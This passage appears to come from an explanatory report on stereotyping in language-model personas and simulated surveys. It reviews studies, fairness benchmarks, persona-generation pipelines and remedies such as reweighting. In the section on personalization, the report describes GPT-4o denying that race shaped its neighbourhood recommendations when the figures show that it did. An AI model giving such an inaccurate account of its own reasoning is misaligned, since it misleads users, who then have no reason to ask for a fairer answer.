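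Chen found something similar with a stricter comparison. A simple table of the most common answers among real people with similar profiles predicted 58.9% of the US answers, and the best model only matched it. For the international questions, the table predicted 38.8%, while the models predicted 17.0–24.9% when they gave single answers. So even a model that knows a lot about a country can fail to add anything to existing survey data.

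### Stereotypes with no basis in people's answers

An invented difference is easiest to recognise when people have no established ideas about the subject. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026), people looked at abstract art and Rorschach inkblots and gave seven associations for each picture: three objects, three concepts and one emotion.

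In one version, 300 participants gave their own associations. In another, 300 participants for each type of group predicted what its members would say, for example what Republicans or Democrats would see. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B, both from 2024, did both versions, but for the first, the prompt told the model that it belonged to a group.

The researchers then had a model guess from the associations alone which of two groups they came from. If the groups' associations don't differ, the guesses should be right about 50% of the time. GPT-4o mini's guesses were right this often:

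| Groups | People's own answers | People's predictions about groups | GPT-4o mini as a member | GPT-4o mini's predictions about groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 49.3% | 65.0% | 50.5% | 90.4% |
| Women and men | 53.8% | 74.8% | 50.9% | 84.9% |
| Introverts and extroverts | 60.0% | 77.1% | 77.3% | 99.9% |
| City and country people | 50.8% | 74.9% | 55.6% | 95.4% |
| Morning and night people | 51.9% | 78.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

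It was hard to tell which group people belonged to from their own associations. When people predicted the answers of others, they moderately amplified tendencies that were already there, which made the groups look more different. The model's predictions separated the groups much more, but the differences it predicted were not amplified versions of those in its own answers as a group member, and they did not match the real differences. Zhao and colleagues call the human pattern stereotype exaggeration and the model's pattern stereotype hallucination. The models still hallucinated stereotypes after the researchers trained them further on real participants' answers.

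GPT-4o mini may be good at recognising its own stereotypes, which would inflate the last column. But when Llama guessed instead, it still correctly identified 94.4% of GPT-4o mini's predictions for city and country people, compared with 49.0% of people's own answers. Both models may also have missed subtle differences between the human groups, so accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that there were none.

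Of the groups in this study, city and country people are the most like regions. The study's most useful finding for persona audits is that asking a model to answer as a city person produced much weaker stereotypes than asking it to predict what city people would say. The prompt "Write a persona of an adult who lives in Kenya" falls between the two, because it asks for one individual but has the model describe that person from outside. Asking for a "typical Kenyan" is closer to asking for a prediction about the group, so it might produce stronger stereotypes.

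### Why the results conflict

The results conflict partly because models exaggerate some attributes more than others. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey. The models relied heavily on party, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately. They were also less accurate for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. A study that groups the same answers by party will therefore tend to find more exaggeration than one that groups them by region. Chen's most extreme US results also concern political views, so they are a poor guide to how models treat places.

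The topic of the question also matters. Models may exaggerate differences that people often write about, such as those between political camps, and miss differences that come from daily experience, such as how easily people can get a service. This would fit Ratto's results and the earlier evidence on reporting bias. The explanation is incomplete, though, because people often write about the gender pay gap and three of the four models in the occupational study still erased it.

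Chen tested prompts that asked for one answer and prompts that asked for a distribution (the probability of each possible answer). The first two columns of numbers below show how far each model's overall distribution of answers was from people's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The other two show Chen's median stereotyping index, where positive values mean exaggeration.

| Survey and model | Distance, single answer | Distance, distribution | Index, single answer | Index, distribution |
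|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.048 | 0.059 |
| US, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.081 | 0.104 |
| US, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.051 | 0.031 |
| International, Haiku 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.046 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| International, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.274 | 0.037 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
| International, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.293 | 0.046 | 0.136 | 0.054 |

Asking for a distribution brought the overall answers much closer to people's in every row but had no consistent effect on stereotyping. The index rose for both Claude models on the US questions, fell for Llama 3.3 70B on both surveys and barely changed for Sonnet on the international ones. A model can therefore give a realistic range of opinion for a whole population and still divide it wrongly among groups. The international figures have the small-sample problem described above.

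The format also produced many unreadable answers. Chen could not read 85% of Llama 3.1 8B's international distributions, or 40% of Haiku's. Accuracy figures that leave out these answers make those models look better than they are.

Smaller changes to a prompt can also alter the results. When Chen reversed the order of the answer options in the US survey, about 10% of Sonnet's answers and 11% of Haiku's changed, compared with 1–3% when the same prompt was rerun. Shor and colleagues found that changing only the order of the facts in a profile could shift estimates of public opinion by more than ten percentage points. Two audits might therefore disagree because one put the country before the occupation and the other after it.

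Finally, studies measure success in different ways, and a change that improves one measure can worsen another. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) warns that such changes can make the overall distribution less accurate. In the earlier example of Region A, a model that gave everyone an interest in robotics would be correct for 12 people in 100, while one that assigned interests at random according to their real shares would be correct for at most 6. The first model has higher individual accuracy, but its topic share for robotics is 100% instead of 12%.

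Error rates for separate groups can also hide the direction of the error. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average error on a vaccine-safety question was 1.62 scale points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. The model misrepresented Republicans more on this question, but the averages ignore the sign of each error, so they don't show whether it overstated or understated the difference between the parties.

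### From attitudes to interests

A model can match the overall figures and still get the regions wrong. Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written trade article, describes two October 2026 studies of synthetic research panels. Both panels matched the overall human answer, but one understated differences between groups and the other exaggerated them by a factor of two to four. Chen's distribution prompts have the same weakness.

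The sizes of the errors found in attitude studies don't apply to personas' hobbies. Most survey questions offer a few fixed answers, often in order from low to high, while a persona's hobby can be one of hundreds. A person can also have several hobbies, and a model often writes them after it has chosen an occupation. Dividing a regional gap among personas by a ratio from an attitude study therefore doesn't reliably correct it. In the running example, dividing the 16-point gap in robotics by Sonnet's median ratio of 2.5 would give an estimate of 6.4 points, although the real gap is 4. If the model had flattened the gap instead, dividing would shrink it further.

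Of Ratto's seven topics, technology use is probably the closest to an interest in technology. But many people use computers because their jobs require it, and Ratto's groups are demographic, so those results are weak evidence of whether a model gives robotics hobbies to people from the right countries. The occupational audit has a closer method, because its models wrote whole personas that could be compared with real shares. Its findings are a reason to look for topics that nearly every persona from a country has, and for topics that hardly any persona from any country has.

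An audit of interests could test whether models mainly exaggerate the differences that people often write about. If they do, the exaggeration should be larger for topics that people often link to a country in writing.

Rankings may be no more reliable than percentages, because Sonnet often picked the wrong top group. A company that asked a model only which region likes robotics most could still choose the wrong region.

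## Can an accurate regional difference still be unfair?

An accurate regional difference can still be unfair, because accuracy is the right standard for only some uses of personas. A pollster simulating a population needs the real share of people interested in each topic. A team testing an app needs unusual users as well as common ones. An assistant that guesses a customer's interests from their region can treat that customer unfairly even if its figures for the region are perfect.

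### One set of personas, different uses

The table compares four ways to assign interests to personas in the running example, where the real shares for robotics are 12% in Region A and 8% in Region B. The distance is the total variation distance introduced earlier. The last column assumes a test with 25 users from Region B.

| Interests given to the personas | Cramér's V | Distance from real shares (A, B) | Chance that no test user from B likes robotics |
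|---|---|---|---|
| The real shares | 0.09 | 0 and 0 points | 12% |
| The average mix in both regions | 0 | 2 and 2 points | 7% |
| One-third for each row of topics, in both regions | 0 | 45 and 45 points | Below 0.01% |
| The model's personas | 0.33 | 8 and 10 points | 36% |

The real shares make the best simulated population, but about one test in eight would include nobody from Region B who likes robotics. If only 1% of people there had a given interest, 78% of tests would include nobody who had it. Equal thirds are best for testing, but they would not work as a simulated population because a third of all adults would be robotics enthusiasts. An auditor who wanted no association between region and interests would reject the set based on the real shares, even though it is the only accurate one.

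None of these sets suits an assistant that fills in profiles of real customers. If 12% of 1,000 users in Region A like robotics and the assistant lists that interest for a random 12%, the total is right, but only about 14 of the 120 users it picks like robotics. It misses the other 106 or so enthusiasts.

*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) argues that rare users often cause the critical failures, and that a set of personas matched to the population contains too few such users. The team used an automated search to improve a program that writes personas, rewarding it for covering a wide range of answers to questionnaires. In simulated trials of a meal-delivery app, 25 of the resulting personas raised 77% of all the problems that any method had found, against 71% for Nvidia's census-based personas. The 25 personas' complaints included shared fridges with no room for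 a week of meals. For an assistant that plans a move to London, the figures were 79% and 54%, but Nvidia's personas were Americans, so that comparison is weak evidence about matching personas to a population. Nobody checked whether real customers would have had the same problems.

Paglieri and colleagues add that a team can always resample a broad set of personas to match real shares. Suppose a team has 1,000 personas for Region A, split equally among robotics, climate and other interests. It could keep all 333 with other interests, 51 with robotics and 43 with climate. But it would need to know the real shares, and good data on interests are scarce. Unusual personas may also be less realistic. Amidei and colleagues warn, citing earlier work, that bias can grow when a persona combines traits that rarely occur together in survey data.

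### The case for no association

Some developers deliberately break the link between region and a persona's other attributes. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had three open models write 743,010 personas, then used the personas to restyle the user's messages in training conversations. At first, the most common occupation for Switzerland was watchmaker or software engineer, and personas from Eastern Europe and Asia leaned towards farming. The researchers so drew occupations from a list of 575, regardless of region. The models still wrote the hobbies, so a Swiss electrician could still be given skiing as a hobby.

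This approach has practical advantages. It needs no data on real people, and anyone can test a model by changing the country in a prompt and seeing whether the interests change. If the training data contain no link between region and robotics, a new model can't learn one from them.

Doan and colleagues probably removed some real differences, since a larger share of people farm in much of Asia than in Switzerland. They could reply that training conversations don't have to represent the population, and that a persona who asks for help with a spreadsheet needn't have a statistically typical job. That reply is convincing as long as the personas are used only as training data, but researchers also reuse public collections for other purposes. Nvidia's personas, for example, served as the test users in *Persona Generators* and as survey profiles in *Necessary for What?*.

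A less obvious objection is that someone has to choose the single mix of interests given to everybody, and that mix may suit some groups better than others. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven models about 120,000 invented requests from American users for universities or neighbourhoods. When a request contained no hint of the user's race, the recommendations were close to those for White users. Users of other races had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that reflected their background. A persona writer that took its "neutral" interests from the best-documented country would likewise give everyone that country's hobbies.

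### The case for real shares

Nvidia's census-based personas follow the opposite principle. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), there are now ten regional collections, and the American one reproduces patterns such as regional variation in education. The argument for this approach is that personas representing a population should match it, and anyone with the statistics can check whether they do. The developer also doesn't have to decide which differences between groups are acceptable.

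Real differences between regions can reflect unequal opportunities. In the earlier example of a composition effect, 20% of graduates liked robotics in both regions, but Region B had fewer graduates. If half of Region B's adults were graduates, as in Region A, and graduates' tastes stayed the same, 12% of its adults would like robotics instead of 8%.

Products based on the real shares can then widen the gap. Suppose each region has 1,000 adults and a company opens 100 robotics clubs, each of which turns one more adult into an enthusiast.

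| How the company places the clubs | Robotics share in A afterwards | Robotics share in B afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half in each region | 17% | 13% | 4 points |
| In proportion to the real shares | 18% | 12% | 6 points |
| All in the region with more enthusiasts | 22% | 8% | 14 points |

A new survey would show whatever pattern the company had created, and personas updated from that survey would be accurate again. The numbers are invented, but Kantharuban and colleagues raise a similar concern about race. They point to redlining, the practice of denying housing and services to minorities outside certain areas of American cities, and warn that chatbots that infer preferences from race could reinforce discrimination on a large scale. They did not measure whether this happens.

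Someone who wants personas to match the real shares could argue that changing them would only hide the problem. If 10% of personas liked robotics in both regions, a charity would see no sign that Region B lacked anything. It would learn more from accurate personas that also showed that graduates in both regions were equally interested. This argument is good when a person studies the figures before making a decision, but weaker when the personas go straight into training data or an automated advertising system, because nobody reads the explanation there.

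### Which differences should count?

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that a fair model should distinguish between groups in some situations and treat them alike in others. One of their examples is Google's Gemini, which ignored a relevant difference when it recommended Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 were based on treating groups alike.

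Wang and colleagues separate questions of fact, such as which region has more robotics enthusiasts, from questions of value, such as whether a charity should favour Region B. A request for "a persona of an adult in Region B" doesn't specify whether the persona should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. They built no test for such requests because they consider them too underspecified to have a right answer.

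Their benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Four sets concern facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation or when American law lets an employer consider religion. The others concern values, such as whether a Lakota tribal member or a white American should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. In each set, half of the questions call for a distinction between two groups and half call for equal treatment. The two scores are

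difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions made where groups should be treated alike).

Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the others. It scores 0.60 (600/1,000) on the first measure and 0.75 (600/(600 + 200)) on the second. Random guessing scores a third on both.

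Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but seldom reached 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse, even on questions of fact. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it after being told to avoid bias.

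Newer models have the same trouble. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, repeated the four sets on values with ten models. These are the difference-awareness scores of GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Subject of the questions | Direct answer | After a follow-up prompt | Two-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful assumption | 17% | 1% | 42% |
| More harmful phrase | 27% | 12% | 44% |
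| Representation in occupations | 77% | 25% | 90% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 12% | 56% |

The follow-up column averages three prompts, two of which asked for an unbiased answer, while the third just repeated the question. In the two-step version, the model first decided whether group membership mattered and then answered. Zhang and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. On the occupation questions, however, GPT-5.6 Luna largely switched from assuming that group membership didn't matter to assuming that it did. It decided that membership mattered 97% of the time, although it mattered in only half of the cases, and its overall accuracy on that set fell from 60% to 52%.

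Individual scores on this benchmark are also sensitive to question format. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same questions in 22 formats. Format explained a median of 90% of the variation in a model's difference-awareness score on a set of questions. The rest came from repeated runs, which may differ very little, so the 90% doesn't measure how far the scores moved. But the models' rankings changed drastically from one format to another.

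The main objection to judging differences case by case is that somebody has to decide which ones are fair. Four of the eight sets that Wang and colleagues built are explicitly about the United States, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rest probably reflect Western values. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) met the same problem when they applied this approach to training in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and used a policy developed with experts to label whether the answer should stay the same, should change, or could do either. They call these labels "contestable normative claims". When they trained a small model only to be more helpful, its answers to the two versions diverged more, even on pairs labelled as needing the same answer. Their corrections slowed the divergence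 but didn't stop it.

The best reply is that the general rules contain value judgements too. Requiring no association is the same as labelling every pair "should stay the same" without giving reasons. Written labels at least let people disagree about particular cases. For regional interests, many cases would be easy to label. Help with assembling a robot should be equally good in both regions, while a search for nearby robotics clubs has to depend on the region. A persona's hobby is harder to label, and "could do either" may fit best until the user explains what the persona is for.

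### When the person has already said something

The case for using an accurate average is weakest when a model knows something about the individual. Suppose that, in both regions, half of robotics enthusiasts and 5% of everyone else subscribe to an electronics magazine. For a subscriber in Region A, the chance that robotics is their main interest is

(0.12 × 0.50) / (0.12 × 0.50 + 0.88 × 0.05) = 58%.

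Two subscribers who reveal exactly the same things about themselves can get different recommendations because of where they live. If the chance that they are interested in robotics is above 50% for the first but 47% for the second, who lives in Region B, an assistant that recommends robotics courses whenever the chance is above 50% will recommend them only to the first. Every number is correct, and the rule makes fewer mistakes overall than one that ignores region. But the second subscriber loses out because of their neighbours' tastes, when the assistant could have asked about their own. If they mention that they build robots, the regional share gives the assistant no further information.

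Models can give a label too much weight even when they have information from the person. In one test, *Necessary for What?* gave models eight of each survey respondent's own answers, along with the demographic profile of another respondent chosen at random. In reality, Americans with high incomes were 45 percentage points more likely than those with middle incomes to own investments outside a retirement account. In the median model's answers, this gap was 51 points when respondents were grouped by the income in the prompt, but 2 points when they were grouped by their actual income. The eight answers may have contained little information about investments, and the study didn't test nationality.

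*The Personalization Mirage*, from August 2026, measures how much models add to a profile when they know only three facts about someone. Twelve models wrote texts such as a dating profile or a letter of recommendation for 150 invented users, and another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged 143,616 claims in those texts. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims went beyond the evidence. On average, 10.5% of all claims were stereotypes based on the user's occupation or demographic group, and 31.1% were inventions with no basis. A claim counted as unsupported even if it matched the user's hidden profile, because the model had no way of knowing that. According to the paper, such guesses can be statistically reasonable, but applying them to individuals "from group statistics is exactly stereotyping".

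The overall rate depends heavily on the task. It was 58% when models described the user's home, which they could hardly do without inventing something, and 27% when they chose a birthday gift. When models were asked to list what they could infer and give their evidence, the judge found only 1–5% of the inferences incorrect. So the models seem able to stay close to the evidence, but often don't when writing for someone.

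The earlier work by Kantharuban and colleagues shows why it is hard to forbid such inferences altogether. Some users want a chatbot to take their background into account, and a chatbot that ignores it would serve them worse than it serves people whose needs match the default. But the models also changed their recommendations when users only hinted at their race, for example by mentioning an organisation associated with it. When users stated their race, the models tended to describe universities to Asian users as strong in science and technology, and to Black users as offering agricultural programmes.

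Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that identity should affect recommendations only when the user wants it to, and that the model should disclose its influence. The models they tested did not disclose it. When GPT-4o denied that race had influenced its choice of neighbourhoods for a Black user, the neighbourhoods were on average 15.9% Black, compared with 12.5% when the request gave no hint of race. A user who believed the denial would have no reason to ask for a different list.

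## What reduces stereotyping without erasing real differences?

The most promising remedy is for the developer to draw each persona's interest from data on real people and have the model write only the text around it. Other remedies change the prompt or correct the finished set of personas. The evidence for all of these remedies concerns demographics, survey answers and political stereotypes, not regional interests.

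### Facts drawn before the model writes

Nvidia's persona collections show how far this approach has come. Meyer and Corneil describe four steps:

1. A program draws scores for five personality traits from a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, then turns each score into a short description. A persona with very high openness, for instance, is "strongly drawn to novelty, art, and abstract concepts".
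2. The statistical model described earlier draws the demographic facts, using census tables and other records.
3. A language model reads the results and writes the persona's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies, in that order.
4. A second request to a language model turns everything into nine descriptions, including one each about sports, arts, travel and food.

The tables help with demographics. *NeMo Data Designer* reports that when Nvidia had a language model generate American personas without them, even the ages did not match the real distribution. But the audits of the Korean collection found that some combinations of attributes are still wrong.

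The model adds hobbies only in the third step, just after writing a cultural background, and no census table constrains them. In the fourth step, the instructions tell the model to suggest cultural heritage through practices and traditions without mentioning it directly. A traditional pastime is an easy way to do that, so the instruction may encourage the stereotyping that an auditor is looking for.

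Different models also generated the American and Japanese collections. Open models such as Mixtral 8x22B generated the text of the first American edition (Nvidia, *Nemotron-Personas*, 2025), while GPT-OSS-120B generated the Japanese edition in Japanese (Nvidia, *Nemotron-Personas-Japan*, 2025). Differences in hobbies between American and Japanese personas could therefore come from the country, the model or the language.

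The pipeline in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) leaves even more to the model. It samples only age, region and personality, and a model writes the occupation as well as the hobbies. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) uses 1,000 of Nvidia's American personas as background for simulated users but does not treat their attributes as true preferences.

Nvidia's software could close the gap, because it can draw one attribute with probabilities that depend on earlier ones. A user with suitable reference data could draw each interest from p(topic | region, education) and give the result to the model as a fixed fact. In Nvidia's own example of adding a field, a language model instead makes up a description of each persona's relationship with technology.

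### Fixed tags, real posts and 177 countries

*Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) describes a tool that sets a persona's hobbies before a language model writes the description. The user lists the possible values of each attribute and their probabilities, and ordinary code draws a set of tags for each persona. One set describes a 22-year-old research assistant who was born in Spain, lives in Africa and sails. The model then writes from these tags, and the tool discards any description that doesn't state or clearly imply at least 90% of them.

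Stereotypes can still get in through the filtering step, when a language model checks the tags before any writing starts and discards personas whose combinations look contradictory or highly improbable. Suppose the user sets the share of robotics enthusiasts in Region B at 8%, and the model rejects a quarter of them as improbable but nobody else. Of 1,000 personas, 60 enthusiasts and 920 others remain, so the share falls to 6.1%. *NeMo Data Designer* warns about this effect and advises users to inspect rejected records as well as accepted ones.

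A persona's wording can also carry a stereotype. In 1,000 personas with a balanced mix of men and women, the model used "resilient" more than twice as often for women (110 times) as for men (45 times). Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues still call such differences marginal because none exceeds about two percentage points of the adjectives counted.

The tool can also flatten differences between regions. In the published examples, the probabilities for each attribute don't depend on the other attributes, so a single list of hobbies would give every country the same mix. A user could preserve real differences by writing a separate configuration for each region, but would need to know how common each hobby actually is there.

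Another approach takes interests from what people post online. For Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHIA*, a language model read the posts of about 3,000 users of the social network Bluesky and wrote a life story for each. The stories were more consistent than those a model had invented without such material: 18% contained a contradiction, against 63%. (The paper's text prints these as 0.18% and 0.63%, which its average number of errors per story rules out.)

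The gain in survey accuracy was smaller. On a distance scale where 0 means identical answers, the personas based on posts scored 0.35 and 0.38 in two Pew surveys, the invented personas 0.35 and 0.43, and real respondents 0.06 and 0.08. The stories also made claims about users that their posts didn't support. The posts supported 58% of the claims when the model had fewer than 20 to work from, and only 75% even when it had more than 200.

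The data source is a serious limitation for regional interests. Rahimzadeh and colleagues kept only English posts from Bluesky, so their Brazilians, for example, would be Brazilians who post there in English. They also had language models infer each persona's demographics from the story. Inferring region this way could bring the stereotype back, since a model might assign robotics enthusiasts to Region A because they like robotics.

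PersonaFactory has by far the widest coverage, with 177 countries and an average of about 4,200 personas for each. That is enough to estimate a 20% topic share in one country to within 1.2 percentage points. Doan and colleagues drew occupations regardless of region but let the models choose hobbies. A separate model judged every profile and found more than slight stereotyping in only 0.2%. That figure may understate the stereotyping, because a judge that scores profiles one at a time can miss a pattern across many of them.

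To avoid stereotypes, the PersonaFactory prompt has models replace any writing habit that would fit most people of the persona's region, gender or level of education. Applied to hobbies, the same rule would flatten real differences between regions, because it would remove popular interests from personas in the regions where they are popular.

| Method | Who or what chooses the occupation | Who or what chooses the interests | Places covered |
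|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Personas | Census-based statistical model | Language model | Ten regional collections |
| Tag-first tool | User's probabilities | User's probabilities | Any the user lists |
| Synthia | Language model, from real posts | Language model, from real posts | English-language Bluesky |
| PersonaFactory | Random draw from 575 jobs | Language model | 177 countries |

### How much the model writes

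The main evidence for limiting how much of a persona the model writes comes from Li and colleagues, who generated about a million American personas with six open models. As the models wrote more of each persona, the simulated election results shifted left. The personas also answered 20 questions about the climate, technology, education, entertainment and shopping. Those with more model-written detail more often chose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and valued the humanities over science and engineering. The descriptions in which models had the most freedom were full of words such as "love", "proud", "community" and "heritage", and rarely mentioned hardship.

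Li and colleagues had no real answers to those 20 questions, so they could show that the personas' answers shifted but not that they shifted away from the truth. They could compare the simulated elections with a real result, and the personas based on census data alone came closest. The most detailed personas gave every state to the Democrats, which also erased the real regional differences in which party wins.

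The personas with more model-written text were also longer, so the study can't fully separate the effect of who wrote the details from the effect of how many there were. The same amount of detail taken from real people may or may not cause less drift. Even so, the safest design is to draw each interest from data and use the model only to describe it.

### Changing the prompt

A developer who has no reference data can ask the model for a distribution of interests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this method verbalized sampling and illustrates it with a prompt that asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A program then picks one joke at random according to those probabilities. For personas, the model would list the main interests of adults in Region A with a probability for each. The program would pick one, and the model would write a persona around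 it.

The random draw has to happen outside the model. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. Across five tasks of this kind, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52. The distance was still 0.52 when the prompt named the bias, but only 0.03 when the model wrote down the probabilities. Raising the temperature would not help, because one task would have needed a setting near 17 and the maximum was 2.

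Verbalized sampling reproduces whatever distribution the model outputs, even a stereotyped one. If the model estimates that 20% of adults in Region A mainly like robotics, about 20% of the personas will too. In Chen's results, described earlier, asking for distributions made answers more accurate overall but did not consistently reduce stereotyping. Most of the models that Borah and colleagues tested also ranked countries' interests less accurately than a random ordering would.

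More variety does not by itself make personas accurate. If a model assigned each of ten hobbies to 10% of personas, the personas would be varied, but the percentages would probably be wrong for every region. *Sample What You Say* (2026) makes this point about methods that restore variety after training. It also describes research that trained models to sample from stated distributions, which improved their sampling even for types of distribution not in the training data. Such training could make a model follow a table of interests more closely, but someone would still have to supply the table.

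Leaving region out of the prompt is simpler, and its effect depends on why regions differ. In the earlier example where education explained the whole regional gap, a model given a persona's education but not its name or place could still reproduce the real shares of 12% and 8%. But leaving region out would erase differences that come from the place itself, such as the difference in interest in ice hockey between Canada and Kenya. The model may also rely on other cues instead, such as occupation.

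The remaining option is to warn the model. In their study of American parties, Jeoung and colleagues tried three prompts:

- The awareness prompt explained how people overestimate traits that distinguish a group, before asking the question.
- The feedback prompt gave the model its first answer along with that explanation and asked for a revision.
- The reasoning prompt asked the model to give reasons for its answer.

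They scored the results with a measure also called kappa, unrelated to Cohen's kappa. It applies to the answer that most distinguishes a group in the model's responses:

kappa = (model's share for the group / model's share for the comparison group) / real share for the group.

For robotics in Region A, the personas score (20/4)/0.12 = 41.7. The real shares give a score of (12/8)/0.12 = 12.5, and equal shares in both regions would give 8.3. A lower score is therefore better only until it reaches the real value, here 12.5. The average scores on the political questions were as follows.

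| Model | No warning | Awareness | Reasoning | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 40.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1 | 26.9 | 23.4 | 14.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| *Real answers* | *17.8* | | | |

All three prompts brought the first four models much closer to the real value, although feedback took Gemini Pro below it. The last two models started below it, and asking for reasons moved both further away. The awareness prompt brought Llama 3 8B closer to the real value, but Jeoung and colleagues treat lower scores as better, so by their standard it made the model worse.

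These averages are rough. Scores varied greatly from question to question, and by the measure of exaggeration reported earlier, Qwen and Llama 3 8B overstated the parties' differences. The models are also old, and placing a party on a scale is a different task from inventing a person's hobby. In other studies, warnings have done little. Li and colleagues tried several prompts that called for neutrality and discouraged stereotypes, and found no substantial difference between them. An instruction to avoid stereotypes also did not significantly reduce them in the Persona Brainstorm Audit. A warning is easy to try, but a developer shouldn't assume it has worked.

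### Reweighting a finished set

If the personas already exist, an auditor can weight them to match the real shares. In the running example, 200 of the 1,000 personas for Region A have robotics as their main interest, but the real share is 12%. The auditor gives each robotics persona a weight of 12/20 = 0.6 and each of the others a weight of 88/80 = 1.1. The robotics personas then count as 120 and the others as 880, so the robotics share is 12%.

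This corrects one cell of the table and leaves the others wrong. Climate rises only from 6% to 6.6%, although the real share is 10%. To correct the whole region, the auditor needs a weight for every topic:

weight = p(topic | region) / q(topic | region).

| Main interest in Region A | Personas | Real share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 200 | 12% | 0.60 | 120 |
| Climate | 60 | 10% | 1.67 | 100 |
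| Everything else | 740 | 78% | 1.05 | 780 |

A team that needs unweighted personas can draw a new set at random, with each persona's chance of being drawn proportional to its weight. Deleting 91 robotics enthusiasts at random would also lower their share to 12% (109 of the remaining 909 personas), but it would not correct the climate share.

Reweighting cannot add an interest that the model never wrote. If 3% of adults in Region A have beekeeping as their main interest but none of the personas do, the formula divides by zero, and the developer has to ask the model for beekeepers explicitly. Reweighting also cannot add variety within an interest. If 100 of the 200 robotics enthusiasts are copies of Mara Lind, she still makes up half of them after reweighting.

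Weighting personas to correct their interests can also distort other attributes. In the earlier breakdown by education, 170 of the 200 enthusiasts were graduates. Weights of 0.6 for enthusiasts and 1.1 for everyone else would reduce the share of graduates in Region A from 50% to 46.5%. Separate weights for graduates and non-graduates would prevent this, but they require the real share of people interested in the topic at each level of education, which published data often lack.

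Finally, weights correct only the set to which someone applies them, not the next persona that the model writes.

### Testing whether a remedy works

A test has to measure exaggeration and flattening together, because forcing equal shares removes all exaggeration by erasing every real difference. Here are some possible results for robotics, where the real shares are 12% and 8%:

| Result | Region A | Region B | Persona gap minus real gap | Average error in the two shares |
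|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 20% | 4% | 12 points | 6 points |
| Equal shares | 12% | 12% | −4 points | 2 points |
| Right gap, wrong level | 24% | 20% | 0 points | 12 points |
| Partial correction | 14% | 7% | 3 points | 1.5 points |

The partial correction is the most accurate of the four and keeps the regions in the right order. An auditor who measured only the association between region and topic would instead choose equal shares, and one who checked only the size of the gap would choose the third row, although it more than doubles the robotics share in Region B.

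Equal shares do fairly well here only because the real gap is small. In the earlier gardening example, they would erase a real gap of 10 points. The test should therefore include both topics on which the regions are known to differ widely and topics on which they hardly differ. The auditor can then apply the earlier verdicts to each pair of region and topic, with and without the remedy. If exaggerated and invented differences fall from 30 pairs in 100 to 5, but flattened ones rise from 10 to 40, the remedy has mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

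With 1,000 personas per region before the remedy and 1,000 after it, the change in the robotics gap has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a smaller change could be due to chance. Reweighting makes a set of personas match the survey used to set the weights, so the auditor should compare the set with a second survey. The auditor should also check that the set's ages, occupations and levels of education are still right.
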